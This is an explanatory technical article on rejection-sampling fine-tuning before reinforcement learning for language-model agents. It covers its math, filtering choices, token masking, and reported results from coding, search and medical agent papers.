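# Rejection-sampling fine-tuning before reinforcement learning for language-model agents

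## What is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and where does it sit before reinforcement learning?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a language model on successful attempts at a task. Engineers run a model many times on a set of tasks, discard the attempts that fail an automatic check, and train a model to reproduce the rest. This has become a common first step in building language-model agents, which work towards a goal over many turns by running commands, searching the web or calling other software. The usual second step is reinforcement learning (RL), where the model makes new attempts and training makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely.

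### One bug, from report to reward

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on real bug reports from Python projects. The agent's first observation is the text of the report. Each action consists of some reasoning and a command, such as a search for a function that the report mentions. The computer runs the command and returns the output or an error message, which is the next observation. This continues for dozens of turns as the agent opens files and edits lines, until it issues a command to submit. The project's tests then run on the edited code, and the attempt earns a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. Partial progress earns nothing, so an agent that finds the right line but gets the indentation wrong receives the same 0 as one that never finds the file.

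The tests here are the verifier. One attempt is called a rollout, and its full record, from bug report to submission, is called a trajectory. The policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ to each possible next action $a_t$, given the history $h_t$ of everything so far, where $\theta$ are the model's adjustable weights. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

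Pass@1 is the chance that a policy solves such a task in a single attempt, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For one bug that the policy fixes with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, and a benchmark score averages this over all the bugs. The average hides how much $p$ varies between bugs. Golubev and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), which had a pass@1 of 11.4% on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. If every bug had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have fixed about 70% of them, but the measured pass@10 was 31.0%. The model fixed some bugs fairly often and most of them not once in ten tries. A policy's coverage is the share of tasks it can solve given many attempts, and it is measured by pass@k at large k.

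Policy entropy describes how varied the agent's attempts are. At each point it is $-\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability that the next token is $v$. If the agent is equally likely to open with any of four commands, each starting with a different token, the entropy at that point is 2 bits. If it opens with one command 99% of the time and a single alternative otherwise, the entropy is about 0.08 bits, and its rollouts will look much alike.

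### What each stage can teach

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a filtered set. Golubev and colleagues ran the original Qwen model ten times on each of 7,249 training tasks, kept the 6,548 trajectories that passed the tests, and went through them once, adjusting the weights to increase

$$\sum_{\tau \in \text{kept}} \; \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

Training on this sum makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in a kept trajectory $\tau$ when it is in the same situation. The sum excludes turns that triggered a formatting error. It has no term for failures or for how much each action contributed to the success, so a pointless detour in a successful trajectory counts as much as the line that fixed the bug.

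RL works on attempts that the current policy has just made. The most common algorithm for language models is GRPO, which samples a group of rollouts on the same task and scores each one against its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Suppose two rollouts out of ten fix the bug. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so each success scores +2 and each failure −0.5. Training then raises the probability of every token in the successes and lowers that of every token in the failures. If all ten fail, every score is zero and that bug produces no update to the policy. Golubev and colleagues used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops such groups, and ran it in two phases, allowing longer trajectories in the second. Their scores on SWE-bench Verified were as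 follows.

| Stage | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 11.4% | 31.0% |
| After rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 20.5% | 43.0% |
| After the first RL phase | 35.7% | 54.6% |
| After the second RL phase | 39.0% | 58.4% |

The pass@10 column helps explain why fine-tuning comes before RL. The original model's pass@10 was 31.0%, so a group of ten rollouts would have contained no success on 69% of the benchmark's bugs. After fine-tuning, that share was 57%. The figures for the training bugs would differ, but there too fine-tuning gave RL more groups in which to compare successes with failures. The main problem fine-tuning had to fix was that the original model often wrote commands in the wrong format. The table has no row for direct RL, meaning RL begun from the original model without fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how far RL would have got alone.

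SFT is well suited to faults of that sort. In *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, a survey of agents that answer questions by searching the web, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) credit SFT with teaching how to call tools and lay out answers, along with basic patterns of stepwise reasoning. But they note that a model that imitates demonstrations picks up one particular way of breaking down a problem. They add that it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because it trains only on histories that someone else's actions produced, and that those mistakes compound at run time. RL does give that practice, but it can only reinforce what the policy samples, so in practice it can't teach a repair that the policy would try once in a million rollouts.

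RL can also fail in ways that SFT does not. In entropy collapse, the policy puts nearly all its probability on one continuation, so the ten rollouts come out nearly identical and exploration stops. In entropy explosion, probability spreads to unlikely tokens until the commands are gibberish. Reward collapse is a sudden, lasting fall in reward, whether or not entropy changes. These failures can occur together. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a 744-billion-parameter open-weight model from Zhipu AI, describes RL in which performance fell drastically after a few steps while entropy dropped sharply. The cause was a software routine that did not always select the same earlier tokens for the model to attend to, and switching to a deterministic routine fixed the problem. An early crash in RL therefore doesn't by itself show that the policy needed better preparation.

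### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

The idea is older than language-model agents. Expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber proposed in 2017 for a board game, alternates between searching for good moves and training a network to imitate them. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues applied a similar loop to language models in STaR. The model writes out its reasoning on each question, is fine-tuned on the reasoning that ends in the right answer, and repeats the cycle. When it fails a question, it gets the answer as a hint and tries to reason towards it. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues applied the method to school mathematics, calling it rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and collected many different correct solutions to each problem. Later that year Singh and colleagues published ReST-EM, which treats sampling-and-filtering and fine-tuning as the two alternating steps of expectation-maximisation, a standard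 statistical procedure.

These all used the loop as the training method, not as preparation for RL. With a reward of 0 or 1, the loop already amounts to a simple form of RL that reinforces successes but doesn't penalize failures.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025 by the Chinese company DeepSeek, instead used rejection sampling between two rounds of RL. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, R1 went through a small round of SFT on curated reasoning, then RL, then a new round of SFT on the RL model's own best outputs, then RL again. Rejection sampling was part of the third step. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) follows that example for a vision-language model meant for physical tasks. Its developers drew four attempts per query from a model that had already been through RL, filtered them down to about a million examples, and used these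 to retrain from the pre-training checkpoint before a second round of RL. In such a pipeline, rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains the model on behavior found through RL, whereas the bug-fixing agent had only the original model's rare successes to learn from.

### Two confusing names

Papers abbreviate rejection-sampling fine-tuning as RFT, which elsewhere stands for reinforcement fine-tuning, meaning RL. In *BrowserAgent*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call their method "Rejection Fine-Tuning" in the abstract but "reinforced fine-tuning" when they describe the data. The method is rejection sampling. They drew four answers per question from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept questions with both right and wrong answers, and trained on the correct answer with the most steps. They did not follow this with RL, and they offer the method as a simpler alternative to it.

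"Cold start" is a more confusing term. It should mean beginning RL with a policy that rarely succeeds, but many papers use it for the training that fixes this problem, so a model "with a cold start" has already been prepared for RL. "Warm start" is clearer and broader. It covers any training that prepares a policy for RL, including SFT on hand-picked examples that no verifier checked.

The term "rejection sampling" is used whether the successful attempts come from the model being trained or from another model, but the difference matters. Golubev and colleagues sampled from the same model they later trained. Often a stronger model generates the trajectories instead, which makes the stage a form of distillation. For *Marathoner* (2026), the large model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 computer tasks in each of three agent programs, and its 40,820 successes became training data for the much smaller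 Qwen3.5-9B. *IterSynth* (2026), a search agent built on Qwen3-8B, was warm-started on roughly 10,000 trajectories from a 397-billion-parameter model, all ending in verified answers, and then trained with RL.

### How common the stage is

Nearly all large open-weight models go through some supervised stage before RL. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) calls SFT followed by RL and on-policy distillation "the standard paradigm". In on-policy distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities on text the student itself generates. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, each with fine-tuning and then GRPO, and merged them through on-policy distillation. GLM-5 went through one broad SFT stage, then separate rounds of RL for reasoning, agent tasks and general behaviour. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) went through SFT, with a larger share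 of agent data than its predecessor, and then three stages of RL.

It is harder to tell how much of this is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, because laboratories filter parts of a very mixed dataset. The GLM-5 team used rejection sampling, among other methods, to improve its agent and coding data. It also kept the mistaken parts of a trajectory in context but excluded them from the training loss, so that the model could learn to correct errors without learning to make them. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA had Kimi K2.6 answer questions about video by writing and running code, and kept the 14,169 trajectories that passed its filters. The main filter was whether the answer matched the reference. The same dataset includes ordinary chat and safety examples. A general-purpose model needs those whether or not RL comes next, so the fact that every laboratory has an SFT stage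 is weak evidence that the stage helps RL.

Not every project runs SFT before RL. Three models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open model family unrelated to Kimi K2, received SFT after RL. They were trained first on all the trajectories, right or wrong, and then again on the correct ones at the end. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) used direct RL, with no supervised stage of their own, and raised the model's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9% to 92.1%. But their starting model had already been through NVIDIA's SFT, which included verified trajectories, and NVIDIA's RL. Much direct RL starts from a model that someone else has already fine-tuned, though less thoroughly than this one.

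Smaller research projects are split on whether to use a warm start. Li and colleagues tabulated work on search agents from February to September 2025 and reported that half skipped it; their tables show 17 papers of 30. Most of those 17 used models of 14 billion parameters or fewer. The 17 include Search-R1, which Li and colleagues treat as the standard example of the approach. RL can therefore run without a warm start on tasks of this kind, but a count of papers cannot establish whether it would have run better with one.

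### Stabiliser or straitjacket

Researchers who use this stage mostly justify it by saying that it makes RL more stable. *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (2025) calls direct RL "unstable and inefficient" because rewards are rare and there are so many possible sequences of actions. Li and colleagues find the same reasons throughout the papers that use a warm start, along with reports of fewer reward collapses early in RL and faster learning.

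SFT may also limit later gains from RL, because it moves probability towards the kept trajectories and away from everything else, and RL then samples from the resulting model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that very long SFT stages can reduce how much a model later gains from RL, but gives no figures. The bug-fixing agent showed no such harm at the scale measured. Fine-tuning raised its pass@10 by 12 points, more than it raised pass@1. But that model initially garbled its commands, so it had a lot to gain from imitation, and ten attempts provide little evidence about rare solutions.

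The two positions are compatible, because a warm start could spare RL a bad beginning and still lower the performance at which it plateaus. The balance might shift with the length of the fine-tuning stage, which Li and colleagues list as an open question. The two sides disagree about whether RL would otherwise have found and built on the attempts that fine-tuning makes rare.

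## How is the filtered training set built and trained on?

The trajectories used in a warm start affect which behaviours the model is likely to produce afterwards and which become rare. Engineers generally build the training set in much the same order. They choose tasks, sample several rollouts of each, run the verifier, often filter the passing rollouts again, mark which tokens count towards the loss, and run SFT. Golubev and colleagues described their bug-fixing agent in enough detail to follow every step.

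### From 21,336 bug reports to 6,548 trajectories

Golubev and colleagues started with SWE-rebench, a public collection of 21,336 tasks from about 3,400 Python repositories, and cut it to 7,249 tasks before any model attempted one. They removed tasks whose tests could pass only if the agent guessed the name of a function that the bug report never mentioned, tasks that needed changes to more than seven files or to at least 500 lines, and tasks that a language model scored as having a vague description or faulty tests. They also ran each task's tests 50 times and dropped the task if the results varied, since an unreliable test would mark some bad fixes as successes and some good ones as failures.

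The ten attempts at each task produced 72,490 rollouts, about 9% of which passed the tests. The prompt for these rollouts included a worked example in which an agent repairs a script that should print prime numbers but also prints 4, 6, 8 and 9. The agent saves the script, runs it to see the fault, corrects the range of a loop, runs it again and submits. Golubev and colleagues removed the example from the prompt for fine-tuning and all later steps, so the model learned to do the same work without it.

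They excluded mainly two kinds of formatting error from the loss. The model either wrapped a command in the wrong marker, so the software found no command to run, or issued several commands in a turn that allowed only one. The faulty turn stayed in the history, so the model trained on the turn after the error message but not on the error itself.

The team fine-tuned the model for a single pass, with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, a batch size of 64 and histories of up to 65,000 tokens. The paper reports 50 updates, but 6,548 trajectories would take about 102 at that batch size, so the team may have packed short trajectories together or dropped some.

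Pass@10 rose by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified but by only 5 points, from 40.0% to 45.0%, on a small batch of newer SWE-rebench tasks from May that the team had kept out of training. Pass@1 on those newer tasks rose from 14.5% to 22.5%.

Every RL run began from the fine-tuned model. The reward differed slightly from the filter, which did not distinguish between a fix that took ten turns and one that took 25. The reward subtracted a penalty that grew with every turn beyond the tenth, so in the first phase a 25-turn fix earned half as much as a ten-turn fix.

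### Which tokens count

SFT trains on the model's own reasoning and commands but not on what the environment returned. To write this token by token, let $m_i$ be 1 for a token that the model wrote and 0 for any other. The usual loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\frac{\sum_{\tau \in \text{kept}} \sum_i m_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\sum_{\tau \in \text{kept}} \sum_i m_i},$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the trajectory and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it. Engineers call this masking. The masked tokens stay in $y_{<i}$, so the model still reads an error message before it learns what to do next. It just doesn't learn to write the error message.

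*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains an agent to query databases, gives two reasons for the mask. Without it, the model would learn to recite rows from the training databases, and the updates would include tokens that the model never chose. The second reason matters most in RL. When a rollout fails, GRPO lowers the probability of its tokens, which without a mask would include accurate error messages that the agent didn't write. *What Broke & Why* warns that the mask is easy to get wrong. It advises building the mask piece by piece along with the trajectory, and stopping the program if the mask and the token sequence differ in length or if the mask leaves no tokens to train on.

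The case for masking in SFT is weaker than its near-universal use suggests. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 50,000 terminal sessions written by the larger model DeepSeek-V3.2. Environment outputs made up about 45% of the tokens. One version of each model was trained only on the actions, and another on both the actions and the environment outputs. Both versions then went through the same GRPO training on 2,392 other terminal tasks.

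After SFT, the two 4B versions had nearly the same pass@1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, at 4.5% and 4.4%. After GRPO, the version trained on actions alone scored 5.6%, and the version also trained on command outputs scored 7.2%. At 8B, including outputs lowered the final pass@1 from 12.3% to 11.0% but raised pass@16 from 23.6% to 27.0%. Zhang and colleagues found that training on actions alone made the model worse than the original at predicting what a command would return, and they suggest that this limited its gains in RL. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the pass@16 gap at 8B is a difference of three tasks. None of the GRPO runs skipped SFT.

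### What the filter tests

Golubev and colleagues filtered on the final outcome alone. Even this simple check doesn't always improve the trained model. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) fine-tuned a student model on a teacher's terminal sessions, using either all of them or only those that passed a verifier. On one set of tasks, the student scored 56.0 with all 35,100 sessions and 56.4 with the 25,400 that passed. On a harder set, it scored 53.2 with all 7,100 sessions and 55.4 with the 3,500 that passed. The filter saved training time, but each score is uncertain by two to three points, so it may or may not have improved the model.

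An outcome check also does not measure how the agent reached its result. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, describe successful coding trajectories in which the agent repeatedly opens the same file or delays making any change. They ranked 155,144 successful trajectories by structural signs of this kind, without a judging model, and the top-ranked ones made better training data than a random selection. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) directly compares selection by behaviour with selection by outcome, for an agent whose task is to train other language models. Fine-tuning Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on trajectories selected for behaviour alone gave a score of 30.66, against 26.13 for selection by outcome alone. The outcome-filtered agent improved on eight of the 12 test settings, against seven for the behaviour-filtered agent, but in two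 settings it never completed a successful training run.

A search agent can guess the right answer after a useless search. Luo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried to filter out such cases in *InfoFlow*. Their system has two parts, a researcher that plans and issues searches and a refiner that summarises the results. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in both roles, they ran 18,000 question-answering tasks twice each and kept the trajectories with correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then removed those that had succeeded by chance or through flawed reasoning. About 3,450 of the 36,000 attempts passed both checks, but this total doesn't show how many the judge removed.

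Luo and colleagues trained both parts on this set. With a 3B researcher, average accuracy on held-out questions rose from 17.2% to 34.3%, and the share of questions with no success in four attempts fell from 76.7% to 46.0%. The researcher's context also grew from 1,071 to 2,612 tokens, and searches per question rose from 2.8 to 4.2, which contradicts the paper's claim that fine-tuning made trajectories less verbose.

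When Luo and colleagues ran RL without this stage, the 7B agent's final accuracy dropped from 47.8% to 32.5% on the held-out questions and from 23.2% to 10.2% on BrowseComp-Plus, a harder search benchmark. This is evidence that the stage as a whole helps, but the comparison did not separate the judge's contribution from that of the answer check.

*From Given to Gathered Evidence* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a medical agent that investigates a patient by requesting MRI scans, measurements and reports. The large model Qwen3.8-Max generated 147,434 of these investigations as candidate training trajectories. To be kept, a trajectory needed at least one tool call and a closing argument that scored 0.4 or more out of 1, but its answer did not have to be correct. Another model, Kimi K2.6, scored the arguments on specific evidence, logical progression, support for the answer and completeness.

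About 140,000 trajectories, or 95%, passed the filter, but the teacher answered only 59.7% of the test questions correctly. If it did about as well on the training questions, more than a third of the kept trajectories end in a wrong answer. The judge also received only text, so it could not check the argument's claims against the scans.

Even so, fine-tuning on this set raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct from 46.0% to 65.7%, above the teacher's own score. RL, with a reward that did depend on the correct answer, raised it to 76.1%. Fine-tuning thus added almost twice as many points as RL, although Shao and colleagues write that imitation teaches only the form of acting and that the genuine gains come from RL. Every RL run started from the fine-tuned model.

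**Single steps.** All three filters above accept or reject whole trajectories. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) points out that this can discard useful material, such as failed installations and dead-end repairs from which an agent might learn to recover. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) keep failed runs but mask the harmful steps, which stay in the context but don't count towards the loss. They sampled 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures from SWE-smith trajectories, a public set of coding runs by a stronger model, 61% of which had failed. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled each step of the sampled failures as good, unnecessary or harmful, for $660 in total.

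*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a JetBrains Research blog post about the project, shows a labelled trajectory in which the agent makes a mistake at the fourth step by starting to edit code before reproducing the bug, against its instructions. At the seventh step, it fixes an error in its own test script, and this step is labelled "recover". Masking lets a model train on a repair like this without training on the mistakes around it.

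The student was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which Slinko and colleagues ran seven times on SWE-bench Verified after each kind of training.

| Training data | Bugs fixed | Pass@7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | – |
| 5,000 failures (average of three trainings) | 28.5% | 42.3% |
| 5,000 failures, harmful steps masked (average of two) | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures | 28.5% | 43.8% |
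| 5,000 successes | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| 5,000 successes, and 5,000 failures with harmful steps masked | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| The same, with harmful steps masked in the successes too | 29.4% | 41.2% |

Training only on the stronger model's failed attempts raised the student's score from 7.0% to 28.5%, so most of the improvement came from imitating the stronger model, even when it failed. Training only on successes instead added 2.4 points, and step masking added another 1.3. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3 points for the gain from masking. But three training runs on the same failed attempts scored 27.7%, 28.8% and 29.1%, so retraining alone can change the result by about as much as masking did. Pass@7 did not improve.

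The critic was also unreliable, catching only 28% of the harmful steps in a set of 444 steps that people had labelled. This may be why masking the successes as well lowered the score, since a weak critic can remove good steps along with bad ones. JetBrains Research says the critic's strictness needs tuning for each dataset. No RL followed, so the experiment didn't test whether step masking gives RL a better starting point.

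| Filter | Who wrote the trajectories | What remained | RL afterwards | RL run without the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass (Golubev and colleagues) | The trained model itself | 6,548 of 72,490 | Yes | No |
| Right answer and sound reasoning (Luo and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | About 3,450 of 36,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Quality of argument (Shao and colleagues) | A stronger model | About 140,000 of 147,434 | Yes | No |
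| Single steps (Slinko and colleagues) | A stronger model | All 10,000, some steps masked | No | – |

### The filter as a reward

When the trajectories come from the model being trained, the first update of SFT is also a step of RL. RL tries to increase the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)].$$

The probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor, the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each observation:

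$$P_\theta(\tau) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

To differentiate $J$, use the identity $\nabla P_\theta = P_\theta \nabla \log P_\theta$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms vanish because they don't depend on $\theta$. What remains is the plain policy gradient, known as REINFORCE:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

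The mask on environment outputs thus follows from the mathematics, at least for RL.

Now let the starting model, with weights $\theta_0$, produce $N$ rollouts, and let $R$ be 1 for those that pass the filter and 0 for the rest. Summing the SFT gradient over the kept trajectories and dividing by $N$ gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\tau_i) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t}).$$

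Discarding a failed sample is the same as multiplying its term by a reward of 0. At $\theta = \theta_0$, the expected value of this expression equals $\nabla J(\theta_0)$. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the SFT and policy gradients in general form and shows that they differ only in the reward factor and the source of the samples. Here, the model generates the samples and the filter determines their rewards.

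This first step therefore rewards whatever the filter tests. In InfoFlow, the filter required a correct answer reached by reasoning that passed a check by Gemini. A task's weight also depends on how many of its successes engineers keep. Suppose the policy solves a task with probability $p$. If they keep every success, the task contributes $\nabla p$ to the update on average. If they keep one success for each solved task, each such task contributes $\nabla p / p$, which gives hard tasks more weight.

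The match is exact only when the sampling policy and the trained policy are the same. It fails for the medical agent and for Step Rejection, where a stronger model wrote the data. Golubev and colleagues trained their model on its own samples, but the match is still only approximate because the prompt included a worked example during sampling but not during training, and the mask removed some turns.

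After the first update, SFT and RL part ways. The model has changed, but the saved trajectories still come from $\theta_0$. To obtain the true policy gradient from them, each trajectory would need a weight of

$$\rho(\tau) = \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(\tau)},$$

the factor by which it has become more or less probable since sampling, where $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the product of the action probabilities. SFT leaves this weight out. Say the starting policy fixes a bug 10% of the time, always in the same way, and training has raised this to 50%. The true gradient would now weight each saved success five times as heavily as SFT does.

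SFT and RL also differ in which final policies they favour. Suppose the policy originally fixed a bug by one method in 8% of attempts and by another in 2%. SFT pulls it towards an 80:20 mixture of the two, because those are their shares of the saved successes. Under RL with a reward of 0 or 1, every mixture that always fixes the bug gets the same reward.

SFT still has a link to the RL objective away from the starting point. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), following Qin and Springenberg, uses the inequality $\rho \geq 1 + \log \rho$ to show that

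$$J(\theta) \geq J(\theta_0) + \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\theta_0}}[R(\tau) \log \rho(\tau)].$$

The right-hand side is the SFT objective, apart from a constant, so SFT raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound equals $J$ at $\theta_0$ and becomes looser as the model moves away from $\theta_0$. In the single-fix example, the bound is 26% when the true success rate is 50%, and 33% when the true rate is 100%. The result also concerns averages over all possible rollouts, whereas with a finite set, a model can raise the SFT objective by memorising the saved trajectories.

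Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested the effect of the missing weight $\rho$ on single-turn mathematics, with each model training on its own answers and no warm start. In each round, the model answered 1,024 problems four times each and trained on the correct answers. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on three benchmarks from 23.6% to 52.3%. Adding $\rho$ for each token, with a limit on how far it could stray from 1, raised the score to 56.1%. Adding it without the limit made results worse. The models generated fresh answers every round, whereas a warm start usually makes all its updates on one saved set.

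### What failures would add

At the first training step, leaving out failures gives the same expected gradient as including them with a negative weight. The probabilities of all trajectories sum to 1, so the average of $\nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)$ over the policy's own rollouts is zero. Subtracting a constant (a baseline) from every reward therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged, even though it gives failures a negative weight.

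The baseline matters when there are ten rollouts instead of infinitely many. Raising the probability of a success lowers the probability of everything else, including good fixes that the policy happened not to try. A negative weight directs part of that reduction at the commands in failed rollouts. GRPO produces negative weights by subtracting the group's average reward from each rollout's reward.

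Saved failures become more useful for training, but also riskier, once the policy has moved away from the saved data. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) note in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that SFT on successes keeps the policy close to the distribution that produced them, which limits how much it can improve before new sampling is needed. But giving saved failures a weight of −1 makes the objective unbounded above, because it keeps increasing as a failed trajectory's probability approaches zero. In their experiments with Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, this badly damaged accuracy. Fresh sampling avoids most of the problem because the policy rarely produces a trajectory again once it has become very unlikely.

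Le Roux and colleagues propose training on successes exactly as SFT does and multiplying each failure's weight by the smaller of $\rho$ and 1. The push against a failure then weakens as the model becomes less likely to produce it. Most warm starts discard failures instead, which is a cruder way to keep training stable over many updates on a fixed set.

In mathematics, leaving wrong answers out of training lowered final scores only slightly. Xiong and colleagues found that training on correct answers alone improved faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 rounds. Policy entropy then fell quickly and GRPO overtook it, finishing at 56.3% against 56.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 28.4% against 27.6% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training on wrong answers could even lower scores. Plain REINFORCE, with a reward of −1 for wrong answers, reached 53.9% and 24.2%. Much of the harm came from problems where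 every sampled answer was wrong, which GRPO ignores.

Golubev and colleagues caution against the common RL practice of discarding rollouts that exceed the model's context. In their runs, the agent was often stuck repeating itself in these rollouts. Without them, training never penalised the loops, and the agent could fall into them more often. SFT on a filtered set doesn't penalise loops either, because a rollout that loops until it runs out of context never passes the tests and so is left out.

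## What does keeping only successes do to the training data?

When engineers discard failed attempts, easy tasks supply most of the training set because they produce most of the successes. The filter also changes the mix of attempts at each task, and an exact formula describes that change.

### Within one task

Let $P(\tau)$ be the probability that the original policy, acting in its environment, produces the trajectory $\tau$ on a given task. $R(\tau)$ is 1 if $\tau$ passes the verifier and 0 otherwise, so the success rate is $p = \sum_\tau P(\tau)R(\tau)$. The kept trajectories follow the distribution

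$$q(\tau) = \frac{P(\tau)\,R(\tau)}{p}.$$

Every failure drops to probability zero, and every success becomes $1/p$ times as likely. Successes keep their proportions to one another, so in the earlier example, two methods that fixed a bug in 8% and 2% of attempts became an 80:20 mixture.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $q$ has moved from $P$. It is the average, over trajectories drawn from $q$, of the logarithm of how much more likely each one has become. Here that factor is the same for all of them, so

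$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,P)=\sum_\tau q(\tau)\ln\frac{q(\tau)}{P(\tau)}=\ln\frac{1}{p}=-\ln p.$$

This is 0.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at $p = 0.8$, 2.3 at $p = 0.1$ and 4.6 at $p = 0.01$, so imitating successes means a larger change on a hard task than on an easy one. It is still the smallest change that removes every failure, because any other distribution $r$ that contains only successes satisfies $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\|P) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\|q) - \ln p$, and the first term on the right is positive.

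Filtering adds no new trajectories. If the policy would never produce a trajectory, then $P(\tau)=0$ and so $q(\tau)=0$. When a stronger model generates the trajectories, $P$ is that model's distribution, and its successes may include much that is new to the student. Training a model on its own successes can make a rare fix common. Because all tasks share the same weights, the model may also learn to apply a fix for one bug to another, but every example in the training set is something it has already done at least once.

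The formula describes unlimited attempts, but a real set is often too small to contain the rarer strategies. If 1% of the successes on a task use a particular strategy and engineers keep 20 successes, the chance that none of them uses it is $0.99^{20}$, or 82%. Engineers would need to keep about 300 to have a 95% chance of including it. The loss is worst for strategies that suit only one task. If a general habit, such as writing a test before editing, appears in 1% of successes on every task, it would still appear about 65 times in a set the size of Golubev and colleagues' 6,548 trajectories.

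### Gambles that paid off

$P(\tau)$ includes the environment's probabilities as well as the policy's, so filtering selects for good luck along with good actions. The model can learn the actions but not the luck. With unlimited data, it would learn to choose action $a$ after history $h$ with probability

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid h) = \pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{S(h,a)}{S(h)},$$

where $S(h,a)$ is the original policy's chance of eventually succeeding once it has taken $a$, and $S(h)$ is its chance before choosing. Suppose an agent picks equally often between a command that always works and one that works only when a server happens to be free, which is half the time. A third of the successes then contain the gamble. An agent that imitates them perfectly gambles a third of the time and succeeds in 83% of attempts, although it could have succeeded in all of them.

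Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example where imitating successful runs yields a negative average reward. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. Of the runs that earned 1, two-thirds took the safe action and a third gambled, so a perfect imitator of those runs averages −0.17 however much data it has. They prove that imitating runs with a given outcome reliably reproduces that outcome only if selecting those runs doesn't change how likely the environment's responses are.

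They also tested this on small game-playing models. A Decision Transformer takes a target score and imitates the runs that reached it. Its best average score at Connect Four, against an opponent that played partly at random, was 0.80 out of 1. This rose to 0.99 when they labelled each run with the average score of runs in which the agent had behaved similarly.

For language-model agents, how much chance affects which attempts succeed depends on the environment. Code in an isolated container usually gives the same result each time, and Golubev and colleagues removed tasks whose tests gave inconsistent results. Live websites and simulated users vary more. Paster and colleagues note that hidden information has the same effect as chance. If an agent submits fixes without running them, some will work and others will fail, and the kept data will contain only the cases where skipping the check did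 no harm.

Fresh sampling gradually corrects the error. In the server example, a second round of sampling, filtering and imitation cuts the gamble's share from a third to a fifth, and a third round cuts it to a ninth. A warm start usually samples only once, so most of the correction happens during RL.

### Across tasks

Engineers usually give every task the same number of attempts, so a task's expected share of the kept data is its success rate divided by the sum of all tasks' success rates. For three tasks with ten attempts each, the shares are as follows.

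| Success rate | Expected successes | Share of the data | Chance of at least one success | Share if at most one is kept per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 78% | Over 99.9% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 20% | 89% | 43% |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 2% | 18% | 9% |

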